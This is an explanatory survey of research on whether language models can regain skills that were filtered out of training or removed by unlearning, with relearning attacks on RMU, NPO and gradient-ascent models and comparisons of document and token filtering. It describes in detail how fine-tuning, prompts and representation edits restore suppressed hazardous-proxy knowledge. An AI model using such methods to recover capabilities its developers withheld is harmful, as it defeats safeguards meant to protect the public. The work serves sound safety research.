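# Can a capable AI system recover skills that were left out of its training?

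## What it means to leave a skill out of an AI system

Leaving a skill out of an AI system means building the system so that it lacks one chosen ability but stays strong at everything else. The ability is usually a dangerous one, such as helping someone plan an attack with a biological agent. The idea applies mainly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn their abilities from enormous quantities of text. Developers can try to keep the dangerous text out of training, or later erase what the model learned from it. The hope is that nobody can use a model for a malicious purpose if the model lacks the capability for it, a claim that *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) summarizes and then disputes.

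A *withheld skill* is a skill or body of knowledge that developers deliberately tried to keep out of a model. Whether withholding it makes anyone safer depends on how easily the model can get it back. A model that can prove theorems, write software and follow a technical manual already has much of what a person needs to learn something new. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warned that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it still has. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list as an unsolved question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from training text that a safety filter has approved.

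### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each *token* that might come next. Tokens are short words or pieces of longer ones. The function's output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*, or parameters. Training runs text through the function and adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

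The quantity that training pushes down is the *loss*. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, … it is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one chance in a hundred contributes 4.6. A model that has learned a lot of medicine will have a low loss on medical articles outside its training text, so researchers use the loss on a subject as a rough gauge of competence in it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did this for their smaller models and set medical exam questions for their largest ones as well.

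*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, on general text. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They don't claim that these models compete with the best of their size. Most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining, according to the studies that Casper and colleagues cite. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the same weights on a smaller, chosen body of text, often to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a *vintage model*, a language model that learned only from text written before a chosen date, here the end of 1930. They pretrained talkie on 260 billion tokens of old books, newspapers and patents, then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Finally, a modern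 model graded how well talkie followed instructions, and they trained talkie on the grades until the average rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The *prompt* is the text the model receives in use, including the user's question and any documents or search results that the surrounding software adds. It changes the model's output but not its weights. A company can keep the weights on its own servers or publish them. A model with published weights is an *open-weight model*. Anyone can download it and train it further, and the company can't recall it.

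### Knowledge, skill and willingness

A model that gives no useful answer may lack knowledge, skill or willingness. For example, a rotation cipher is a simple code that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The fact that Julius Caesar apparently used a shift of three (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*) is a piece of knowledge. Decoding forty lines of the cipher into English without a mistake is a skill. A model that could do this but has learned to reply that it can't help with secret messages lacks only willingness.

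Knowledge and skill are hard to separate. Barez and colleagues describe knowledge as typically localized, a specific fact or pattern, whereas a capability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together, possibly from different fields, and so is spread more widely through the model's weights. A developer can list facts to remove, but it is much less clear what to list for a skill. A harmful skill may also arise from facts that all look harmless.

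Leaving a skill out of a model is different from making the model unwilling to use it. Developers shape willingness through fine-tuning, by rewarding the model for declining dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford point out that the capability remains in the model, and a clever prompt or some further training can bring it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, similarly contrasts refusal training, which teaches a capable model to say no, with filtering, which aims to stop the capability from forming. The methods also suit different targets. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains can build a durable safeguard, but filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusal does not. Recovery concerns only missing knowledge and skills, because a model that merely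 refuses still has them.

### Filtering and unlearning

Withholding a skill requires separating the *forget domain*, the subject the model should not know, from the *retain domain*, everything it should still know. The boundary is seldom clear. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their forget domain and kept the closely related subject of biology in the retain domain, so a good method had to remove the model's medical knowledge without damaging its knowledge of biology. Medicine served as *proxy knowledge*, harmless knowledge that researchers measure in place of the dangerous kind, because models of the size Rathi and Radford could afford would have been too weak to show any dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues used a proxy closer to the dangerous knowledge, a public set of questions on virology, genetic techniques and similar topics that experts wrote to be related to biological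 threats but still harmless.

*Data filtering* removes text on the forget domain before the model trains on it. O'Brien and colleagues' filter first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms, which takes little compute. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90 percent of the total, pass without further checks. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on expert-labeled examples, and the filter discards those that score above a threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document that the word list flags, including a good deal of harmless biology text. Rathi and Radford instead filter single tokens within a document. Either the model still reads the flagged token but training ignores its prediction of it, or a blank placeholder replaces the token.

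*Unlearning* changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen skill or piece of knowledge. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the target precisely. Let p* be the output probabilities of a model that developers retrained from scratch without the forget data. Unlearning looks for

pᵤ = arg min D(p, p*)

that is, for the reachable model whose probabilities p lie closest to p*, where D is some measure of the distance between the two. The most direct method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget text and pushes the loss up. Used alone it tends to wreck the model's other abilities, so developers usually add a term for the retain domain and minimize L_forget + λ·L_retain, with λ setting how much weight the retained abilities get. Ren and colleagues separate methods that aim to erase knowledge from methods that only keep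 it out of the output, and they report growing doubt about whether the erasing methods really erase. Skills that developers suppress after training tend to return quickly under further training, while filtering holds up for longer.

The retrained model p* in that definition is a model whose training data was perfectly filtered. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that unlearning, defined this way, cannot remove knowledge better than never training on it, so if a perfectly filtered model can still end up doing the forbidden thing, perfect unlearning will not prevent it either.

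### Five ways back, tried on one cipher

Suppose that developers remove every mention of the rotation cipher from a model's training text. The cipher numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and, with a shift of k, replaces the plain letter p with c = (p + k) mod 26, where "mod 26" means that the count starts again at A after Z. Decoding is p = (c − k) mod 26. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. The finished model has had no training on the cipher, but it is otherwise a normal, capable model that can read English, recite the alphabet and subtract. It could recover the cipher through further training, learning at the time of use, inference from hints, derivation, or composition of skills that it already has.

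*Relearning* is further training on the withheld subject. It requires text about the subject, such as a cipher tutorial or a file of pairs like FDW and CAT, as well as computing power and access to the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An outsider could retrain a closed model only if the company offered fine-tuning as a service and failed to notice what the customer was training on. Relearning changes the weights, so the model keeps the skill without any reminder, and copies of the retrained model have it too.

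A model needs much less for *in-context learning*, in which it picks up a skill from examples or documents in the prompt, with no change to its weights. One of the prompts in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) has a sentence explaining that each letter moves 13 places forward, one worked pair ("Stay here!" and "Fgnl urer!"), and a new message to decode. Our imaginary model would need about that much. Levine and colleagues showed talkie a short Python program that shifts every letter forward by five, along with a few other sample programs, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to write the program that shifts them back. Ciphers of this kind are far older than 1930, so the skill talkie had been missing was programming. The feat was also small, since every correct program from the vintage models was a single line or a slight change to an example. A person doesn't have to type in the explanation,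 since a model with a search tool may acquire a missing capability from what it retrieves, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes.

Inference from hints needs no help from the user, because the hints are already in the training text. Prabhakar and colleagues mention that internet forums use the 13-place shift to hide spoilers. A filter might delete every tutorial but miss those threads, leaving a scrambled line in one document and the same line in plain English in another. Neither document states the rule, but enough such pairs determine it. Drawing a conclusion from facts spread over the training data, none of which is in the prompt, is called *out-of-context reasoning*. For *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on documents that each held one input and one output of an unnamed function, then asked it to define the function. One of the functions was x + 14, which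 is a rotation cipher without the wrap-around at Z. The model could define some functions but not others. Leakage is a simpler problem, in which the forbidden text itself gets past the filter. Talkie's date filter let some later documents through, so talkie has some awareness of the Second World War.

*Rederivation* is reaching withheld knowledge without hints, by reasoning from what the model still knows. It requires a problem that calls for the missing idea and enough room to reason. Suppose a model that was never taught shift ciphers is given the letters FDW and told that they hide an English word. Moving each letter back one place gives ECV, two places gives DBU, and three gives CAT. There are only 25 shifts to try, and the right one is obvious because it produces a word. The cipher is therefore unusually easy to rederive, whereas a laboratory procedure has no comparable check that can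 be done on paper.

Shumailov and colleagues use a toy example to explain why filtering can't remove the ingredients of a skill. A model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If developers delete the tiger, every feature needed to define one remains, because the model also uses "big" and "striped" for the zebra. Deleting those features too would damage its concept of a zebra. For the cipher, the ingredients are the alphabet and subtraction, which no developer would remove.

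*Composition* means combining skills that a model already has to do a task it was not trained on. The rule may be obvious, and the difficulty is in applying it. Decoding a letter in a shift cipher takes a conversion to a number, a subtraction and a conversion back, and the model has practised each of these separately. The prompt gives the task and perhaps a suggestion of how to split it up. A model can have all the necessary skills and still fail to combine them. Prabhakar and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the cipher. It was nearly perfect when the cipher was posed as a number puzzle, but it averaged 32 percent on letters, even with a worked example that went letter by letter. Accuracy generally fell as the number of places to count rose, but it jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most counting and is by far the most common shift on the web. These scores are long out of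 date as a guide to what models can do, but they show the difference between ability that comes from practising the task itself and ability that comes from combining other skills. Filtering cipher text out of the training data would presumably have removed the jump and left the rest of the model's accuracy unchanged.

An attacker can combine methods of recovering a missing skill. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, tested attacks that fine-tuned a model and then put relevant documents in its prompt.

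### Whether a skill returns, and what its return costs

To judge whether a skill has returned, researchers usually compare the model with one of the same size and design that trained on everything, and treat chance as the floor. O'Brien and colleagues used questions with four answers each, so guessing scores 25 percent, and they trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50 percent. By this standard, a filtered model that climbs back to 50 percent has recovered everything the filter withheld, though it is still far from expert. "Full recovery" in such experiments therefore means matching one particular model, often a weak one.

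According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so defenders can only hope to make the job onerous. The standard measure of the effort required is *relearning cost*, the amount of further training text a model needs to match one from which nothing was withheld. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) fine-tune each model on medical papers and count the tokens until its loss on other medical papers falls to that of the unfiltered model. They assume the attacker uses whichever training settings get there fastest. Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown instead measures the gap before anyone tries to close it. A slowdown of 100 means that the filtered model is as poor at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a hundredth of the pretraining compute.

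Neither number applies to methods that recover a skill without changing the model's weights. The effort those methods take is measured by the length of the document someone has to supply, the amount of reasoning, the expertise of the person asking, or the number of tries. Levine and colleagues counted a programming problem as solved if one attempt in a hundred worked. A user who can run each program can easily check which ones work, but a hundred attempts are much less useful to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

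## Relearning skills that were suppressed after training

Further training is the best-studied way for a model to recover a missing skill, and the clearest case is a model that had the skill until developers used unlearning to take it away. If unlearning deletes the knowledge, an attacker has to teach the subject again from the start. If it only keeps the model from using that knowledge in its output, a little training may restore the skill, possibly even with text that doesn't cover the dangerous subject. The two outcomes look the same on a test of the subject, so researchers have had to find other ways to tell them apart.

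### How gradient ascent and RMU change a model

Gradient ascent, or training in reverse, moves each weight slightly in the direction that raises the loss on text from the domain to be forgotten. The loss on a token grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, and it starts to damage weights that other abilities depend on.

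Negative preference optimization, or NPO, slows the damage. Let r be the probability that the model now gives a forget-domain text, divided by the probability it gave the same text before unlearning. The loss that Ren and colleagues give for NPO simplifies to

L = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

averaged over the forget-domain texts, where β is a positive constant. At the start r is 1. As r falls toward 0, L levels off at 0 and the pressure on the weights fades. With either method, the retain term can be ordinary training on retain-domain text, or a penalty when the output probabilities drift from the original model's.

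Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that works on the inside of the model instead of its output. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's internal representation, and passes it to the next layer. *Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, trains a few of the lower layers to minimize

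L = mean ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean ‖M(t) − M_ref(t)‖²

The first average runs over forget-domain tokens and the second over retain-domain tokens. M(t) is the representation of token t in the model under training, and M_ref(t) is its representation in an untouched copy. The vector u has a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The first term pushes the representation of every forget-domain token toward the same meaningless vector, while the second keeps the representations of retain-domain tokens close to their original values. When someone asks the finished model about virology, the later layers receive noise and can't produce an answer.

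In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe RMU as highly sensitive to keywords, distorting the representations of every token that follows a hazardous concept in a prompt. The layers that RMU doesn't train keep their pretrained weights. Ren and colleagues classify RMU as a method that aims only to suppress knowledge, whereas gradient ascent and NPO at least aim to remove it.

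### Why a low score proves little

These methods are usually tested on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose biology section has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Guessing scores 25 percent. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can lower a model's score on these questions without much loss on a test of general knowledge. A model that knew no biology would score near 25 percent, but so would a model that knew biology well and had its representations scrambled whenever the subject came up.

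RMU models are much closer to the scrambled case. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous abilities. Removing certain directions from the model's representations while it runs, without changing its weights, brought the biology score back to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. Neither procedure taught the model any biology, so the answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

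Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, explain how low scores after unlearning can mislead. A small change to the weights near the output can greatly shift the final probabilities while leaving the representations in earlier layers almost unchanged. They put the open-weight model Yi-6B through a hundred successive rounds of gradient ascent, each on new forget text (material the model was meant to unlearn). Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 9.1 percent on the forget text and from 65.5 to 6.2 percent on the retain text (material it was meant to keep). After they briefly fine-tuned the model on the forget text, accuracy rose to 80.0 and 65.0 percent respectively. The recovery on the forget text is weak evidence that the abilities had survived, because the model had just trained on that material. The recovery on the retain text is much stronger evidence, because the fine-tuning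 included none of that text, and a model that had really lost those abilities could hardly have regained them from the forget text.

At a learning rate six times higher (each update moves the weights further), the same procedure permanently damaged the model. Accuracy fell to zero on both texts, and relearning brought it back only to about 2 percent. Exam scores were very poor in both runs, but Xu and colleagues could tell the runs apart before relearning by measuring how far the representations had moved from the original model's. The average distance was about 12 in the run that recovered and about 133 in the one that didn't.

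### Recovery from loosely related text

In 2024 it was still unclear how much an attacker needed to recover unlearned knowledge. Earlier researchers had mostly fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forgotten text itself, which could simply teach the material again. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) left the answers out of the relearning text. In one experiment, they took a model that had learned facts about invented authors and used gradient ascent to suppress the facts about ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about the same authors, leaving out every pair that mentioned one book, "Le Petit Sultan". Asked to continue a list of that author's books, the unlearned model had offered "Tensor Law", but after relearning it gave "Le Petit Sultan". In a similar experiment with Harry Potter, the model recovered the name Hermione Granger after relearning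 on text in which no sentence contained "Hermione" or "Granger".

The attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often as the unlearning went on longer. It also worked on WMDP. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that the paragraphs contained no direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 then graded free-form answers to 70 questions on a scale of one to ten. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the average to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.2. For NPO, the scores were 1 and 5.08. RMU was harder to reverse. Relearning easily restored multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get the model to complete sentences again.

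They used a toy experiment to show why this happens. They trained a model on long strings of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the strings until the model never produced the pair. Next they retrained it on the same strings cut off at "Anthony". As the model became more likely to write "Anthony", it also became more likely to write "Mark" after it, though "Mark" was never a training target during relearning. When the pair had occurred seven times in the original strings, 17 relearning steps brought it back in every test. With three occurrences it came back in 23 percent of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name but left the association between them in place.

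Part of the improvement on WMDP may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge, because paragraphs of general virology could make some answers easier to work out even if they don't contain the answers themselves.

### Testing facts that the relearning text cannot supply

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the exact years of twentieth-century events, so that learning some of them would not help a model work out the rest. Developers first unlearn all of the facts. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on four-fifths of them (628 in each dataset), written as multiple-choice questions. The test uses the remaining 157, which the attacker has never seen.

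They define removal in terms of *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be an answer that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let W be the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if I(W; Y) = 0. This means that if the true year had been 1949, the weights would have come out the same, apart from the ordinary randomness of training.

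The return of facts absent from the relearning text is the decisive sign of suppression. Fine-tuning can get information about the held-out answers only from the weights and the relearning text. If the two together contain none, no training procedure can lift accuracy above guessing. If accuracy rises well above guessing and the relearning text couldn't have supplied the answers, the information must have come from the weights. Fast relearning of facts that *are* in the relearning text is weaker evidence, because a capable model can memorize new facts quickly.

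Deeb and Roger ran the test on an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, using three unlearning methods: gradient ascent plus a retain term, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. On three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. That ratio slightly overstates recovery because correct guesses count toward it. If the original scored 60 percent, a model that knew nothing would still get a ratio of 42 percent, though this is far below 88. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25 percent, the model still recovered the dates.

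The researchers also checked their test on one model that certainly lacked the facts and another that certainly still contained them. The first model had never seen a list of random names and birth years. They fine-tuned it on part of the list and tested it on the rest, and the best score they could get was 31.2 percent. They taught the second model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and unlearned the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent, and the test brought it back to 83 percent.

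When Deeb and Roger added the random birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the normal way, two of the three unlearning methods held the recovery rate under 35 percent, though RMU still failed. An early version of the dataset had hidden this result because it gave some names two different birthdays. In a note to his post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger says that a reviewer's comment led them to the error, and that unlearning did seem to remove the corrected birthdays. He and Deeb suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Much unlearning research, including Hu and colleagues' experiment with the invented authors, uses facts that researchers added by fine-tuning, so its results may make unlearning look more reliable than it would be on dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

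### What brings the forgotten material back

Harmless training text can bring back forgotten material that it doesn't contain, which is called benign relearning. Hu and other researchers later built BLUR, a benchmark that sorts relearning text by how closely its topic matches the forgotten material, and concluded in 2025 that closer topics bring back more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). BLUR's relearning sets differed in size, and each model trained on its set once, so larger sets gave the model more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On the Harry Potter material, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" did about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

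They propose that sentence structure matters more than topic. To test this, they unlearned facts about ten invented authors and tried to recover the authors' full names with two relearning sets. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and these questions included the forgotten names. The other contained questions asking for full names in the same wording as the forgotten questions, but about different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the same-author set brought back none of the names as answers. Training on the same-wording set brought them back within a few updates, even though none of the forgotten authors appeared in it.

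Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to the tokens that unlearning had suppressed. An answer such as "The full name of the author is …" is mostly stock wording that recurs across many answers, and only the last few tokens are secret. They measured the loss on the two kinds of token separately and found that gradient ascent raised it much more on the stock wording. Training on the same sentence with a different name restores the stock wording, which also brings back the forgotten name.

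Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, so there is no stock wording to suppress. After 50 unlearning steps on the paraphrased questions, relearning on the same-wording set no longer restored the names, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. This is an improvement, but the facts were again fine-tuned into the model, and the dataset's phrasing is unusually rigid. On WMDP, all of BLUR's relearning sets have low structural similarity to the test questions (0.18 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1), so structure explains less there. Deeb and Roger's results don't depend on which explanation is right, because they tested only whether the held-out facts return.

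### Unlearning in 2026

Newer methods do far less damage to the rest of the model. For example, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, replace gradient ascent with a loss that has a built-in stopping point. For each forget-domain token it is

L = max(0, τ · log V − H)

where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, H is the entropy of the model's prediction (how evenly it spreads probability over the vocabulary), and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the prediction is uncertain enough, the loss is exactly zero and training leaves that token alone. Before each forgetting step, several steps of ordinary training on retain text repair the damage from the previous one. Under four unlearning requests in a row, BLADE stayed stable while the best competing method collapsed.

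On the invented authors, BLADE scored at least 0.80 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness. On the smallest set, a model retrained without the forgotten authors scored only 0.655. That model had never learned about these authors, but it lost points because its plausible guesses shared wording with the true answers. If unlearning aims to match such a model, a score that ranks BLADE above it must partly measure how thoroughly a model avoids the answers, rather than whether it lacks the knowledge.

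Deeb and Roger's test is a better measure, and some developers of new unlearning methods now use it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to WMDP questions and to the dates of events. The paper also corrects a flaw in how researchers compare methods. Gains in accuracy from relearning are hard to interpret when one method starts from a lower score than another, so the paper compares versions of each model with nearly the same accuracy before the attack. In this comparison, the attacker recovered less with the new method, which is progress, but still recovered some.

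### Whether slow relearning proves absence

Slow recovery doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge, because developers can make relearning slow on purpose. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a model that the unlearning method NPO had reduced to 26 percent on WMDP biology, about guessing level. After three passes through the relearning text, the model scored 51 percent. The paper reports that its own method prevents this recovery. The method relies on plateaus, flat stretches of the loss where training makes little progress. A plateau would slow an attacker whether or not the facts were still in the weights.

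Roger describes an extreme version in which developers use a perfect defense against fine-tuning on a model that kept all its dangerous knowledge but reveals it only to someone with a password. An attacker without the password could not recover the knowledge, so Deeb and Roger's test would wrongly indicate that it was gone. Existing defenses are much weaker. When Deeb and Roger attacked a model protected by one of them, RepNoise, and searched widely for good training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Roger adds that another defense fails against LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. Slow recovery may therefore mean only that the attacker chose poor settings. The test can also miss information if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, because restoring some facts would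 then not help recover the others.

The same caution applies to the one case in which Xu and colleagues found forgetting that looked targeted and that they call "seemingly irreversible". Selective unlearning cut Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget text from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, with a smaller loss elsewhere. Training on unrelated text, which included none of the forget text, raised it only to 31.5 percent, but in their main experiments a tenth of the forget text had been enough to restore performance.

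Fast relearning is also ambiguous, because a model might quickly relearn knowledge that had been fully removed. A commenter on Roger's post imagined removing everything about Harry Potter from a model with perfect precision. The gap left behind might fit that knowledge so exactly that a little Harry Potter text would restore all of it. Roger replied that such a gap might be no safer than the knowledge itself if an attacker or the model could use it to work out what had been removed.

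Relearning is fast or slow only relative to the number of training steps a model without the knowledge would need, and Deeb and Roger point out that relearning speed is usually reported without this baseline. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) provides one by applying the same relearning to a model trained only on the retain data. The other models first unlearned a tenth of the dataset, and then every model was trained on a tenth of the forgotten data. The researchers measured the shortest prompt that made a model reproduce the rest of an answer. The retain-only model stayed poor at this throughout. RMU models rebounded, while a version of NPO with a different rule for updating the weights stayed close to the retain-only model. This match is good evidence that the unlearning withstands this particular attack, but a defense that merely slowed training could produce the same result.

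Ideally, researchers would read a model's weights to see whether the suppressed knowledge is still there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* does this for two-layer networks, which are small enough to read directly. Nobody can yet read a large language model that way.

Withheld skills are harder to test than facts. Deeb and Roger's method needs items that reveal nothing about each other, and they say they can't see how to split an ability like coding into such items, because practice on one program helps with the next. Roger suggests that developers could still target a skill through the facts it depends on, as writing Python depends on knowing its syntax. For a whole skill, researchers can therefore only compare how much training each model needs to recover it. The natural comparison is with a model whose developers filtered the subject out before training,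 and restoring the subject to that model takes far more text than restoring it after RMU.

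## Relearning skills whose data was never seen

Measurements of how much text it takes to teach a model a subject that was filtered out of its training data range from about 100,000 tokens to more than 300 million. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each group of researchers counted as having learned the subject.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from examples of the material they wanted to remove. A large language model picked out key terms for the word list from the 24,453 documents that the makers of WMDP had gathered as forget-domain text. A classifier trained on 198,184 labeled documents checks flagged documents. Filtering all the data took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model.

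The filter had two stages, a word list and a classifier, but most of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured came from the word list, because the classifier was applied to little of the pretraining data. Pretraining ran through 500 billion tokens of general web text and then 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. For both of the main filtered models, the word list alone filtered the web text, removing 8.42 percent of the documents. The classifier was used only on the last 50 billion tokens of one model, where it cut the share of removed documents from 9.36 to 4.96 percent.

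The researchers also had to fix the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, well above chance, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model isn't shown the choices and they compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored at chance on this second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models that had gone through *circuit breaking*, an unlearning method that pushes a model's representations of text from the forget domain at right angles to the original ones. Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

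The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents, in two passes. This took 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Two runs trained all the weights and two trained only small add-ons. The filtered models still resisted the attack at the end, whereas earlier defenses, which developers add after training, consistently failed within several hundred steps. The methods differed even more clearly under a milder attack, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change, which is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out.

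One attack worked surprisingly well on filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues searched for small changes to a model's internal representations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes during the test. Scores rose on the multiple-choice test but not on the version without choices. The researchers suspect that the changes taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biology.

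The researchers also tried to improve on filtering alone by teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-domain documents in two versions, one with errors a nonexpert would miss and one with radical changes, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they also often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because text that resembled biology was enough to help a model exploit shortcuts in the questions.

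### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of non-medical text and still lets through medical sentences in articles about something else. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical.

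Rathi and Radford labeled single tokens with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal representations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable theme. They picked 600 medical features and counted a token as medical if at least two of these responded far above their average. The label then spread to neighboring tokens that set off at least one, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter." Running the autoencoder over an entire training corpus would take too much computation, so they used 8.2 million labeled tokens to train a small classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions, because only context shows whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term. It disagreed with the labels on about 11 percent of tokens.

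In tests of many filtering thresholds on models with 521 million weights, token filtering harmed biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

The compute slowdown puts a number on that loss of ability. On logarithmic axes, the medical loss of unfiltered models falls along a roughly straight line as pretraining compute C grows, so

L = k · C^(−α)

where k and α come from the fit. Suppose that a filtered model used compute C_f and ended with medical loss L_f. An unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with

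C_b = (k / L_f)^(1/α)

and the slowdown is C_f / C_b. At 1.8 billion weights it was over 7,000 for token filtering with a blank placeholder and around 30 for document filtering.

These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of the number of weights. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model is about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with 330 million weights, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to one with about 22 million. The smallest model in their series had 61 million weights, so the 7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated beyond the data and is safer to read as "thousands".

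Other tests also indicated that the medical ability was mostly gone. The 1.8-billion-weight models trained on filtered data scored near chance on Indian and American medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in other subjects. Token filtering also reduced the correctness of free-form answers to common health questions at least tenfold, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. One filtered model wrongly stated that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

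Relearning narrowed the gaps between methods. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until its loss on other PubMed papers matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method. A model whose training left medical tokens visible but ignored its predictions of them needed three times as many, and one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. The last result seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that document filtering outlasts unlearning by more than a factor of ten, mainly because the two groups measured recovery differently.

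Randomly flipping even a small share of the labels made token filtering much less effective. To compensate for labeling errors, Rathi and Radford propose filtering far more aggressively, accepting some damage to every subject, and relying on a larger model to learn the harmless material from what is left. Starting the filter 40 percent of the way through pretraining also made it about ten times less effective.

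### Confining a subject to weights that developers delete

Every large filter misses some hazardous documents and flags some harmless ones, and reducing one error increases the other. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of what it flags is hazardous. Shilov and colleagues instead propose *knowledge localization*, in which the model trains on everything but stores the hazardous knowledge in a small set of weights that developers later erase.

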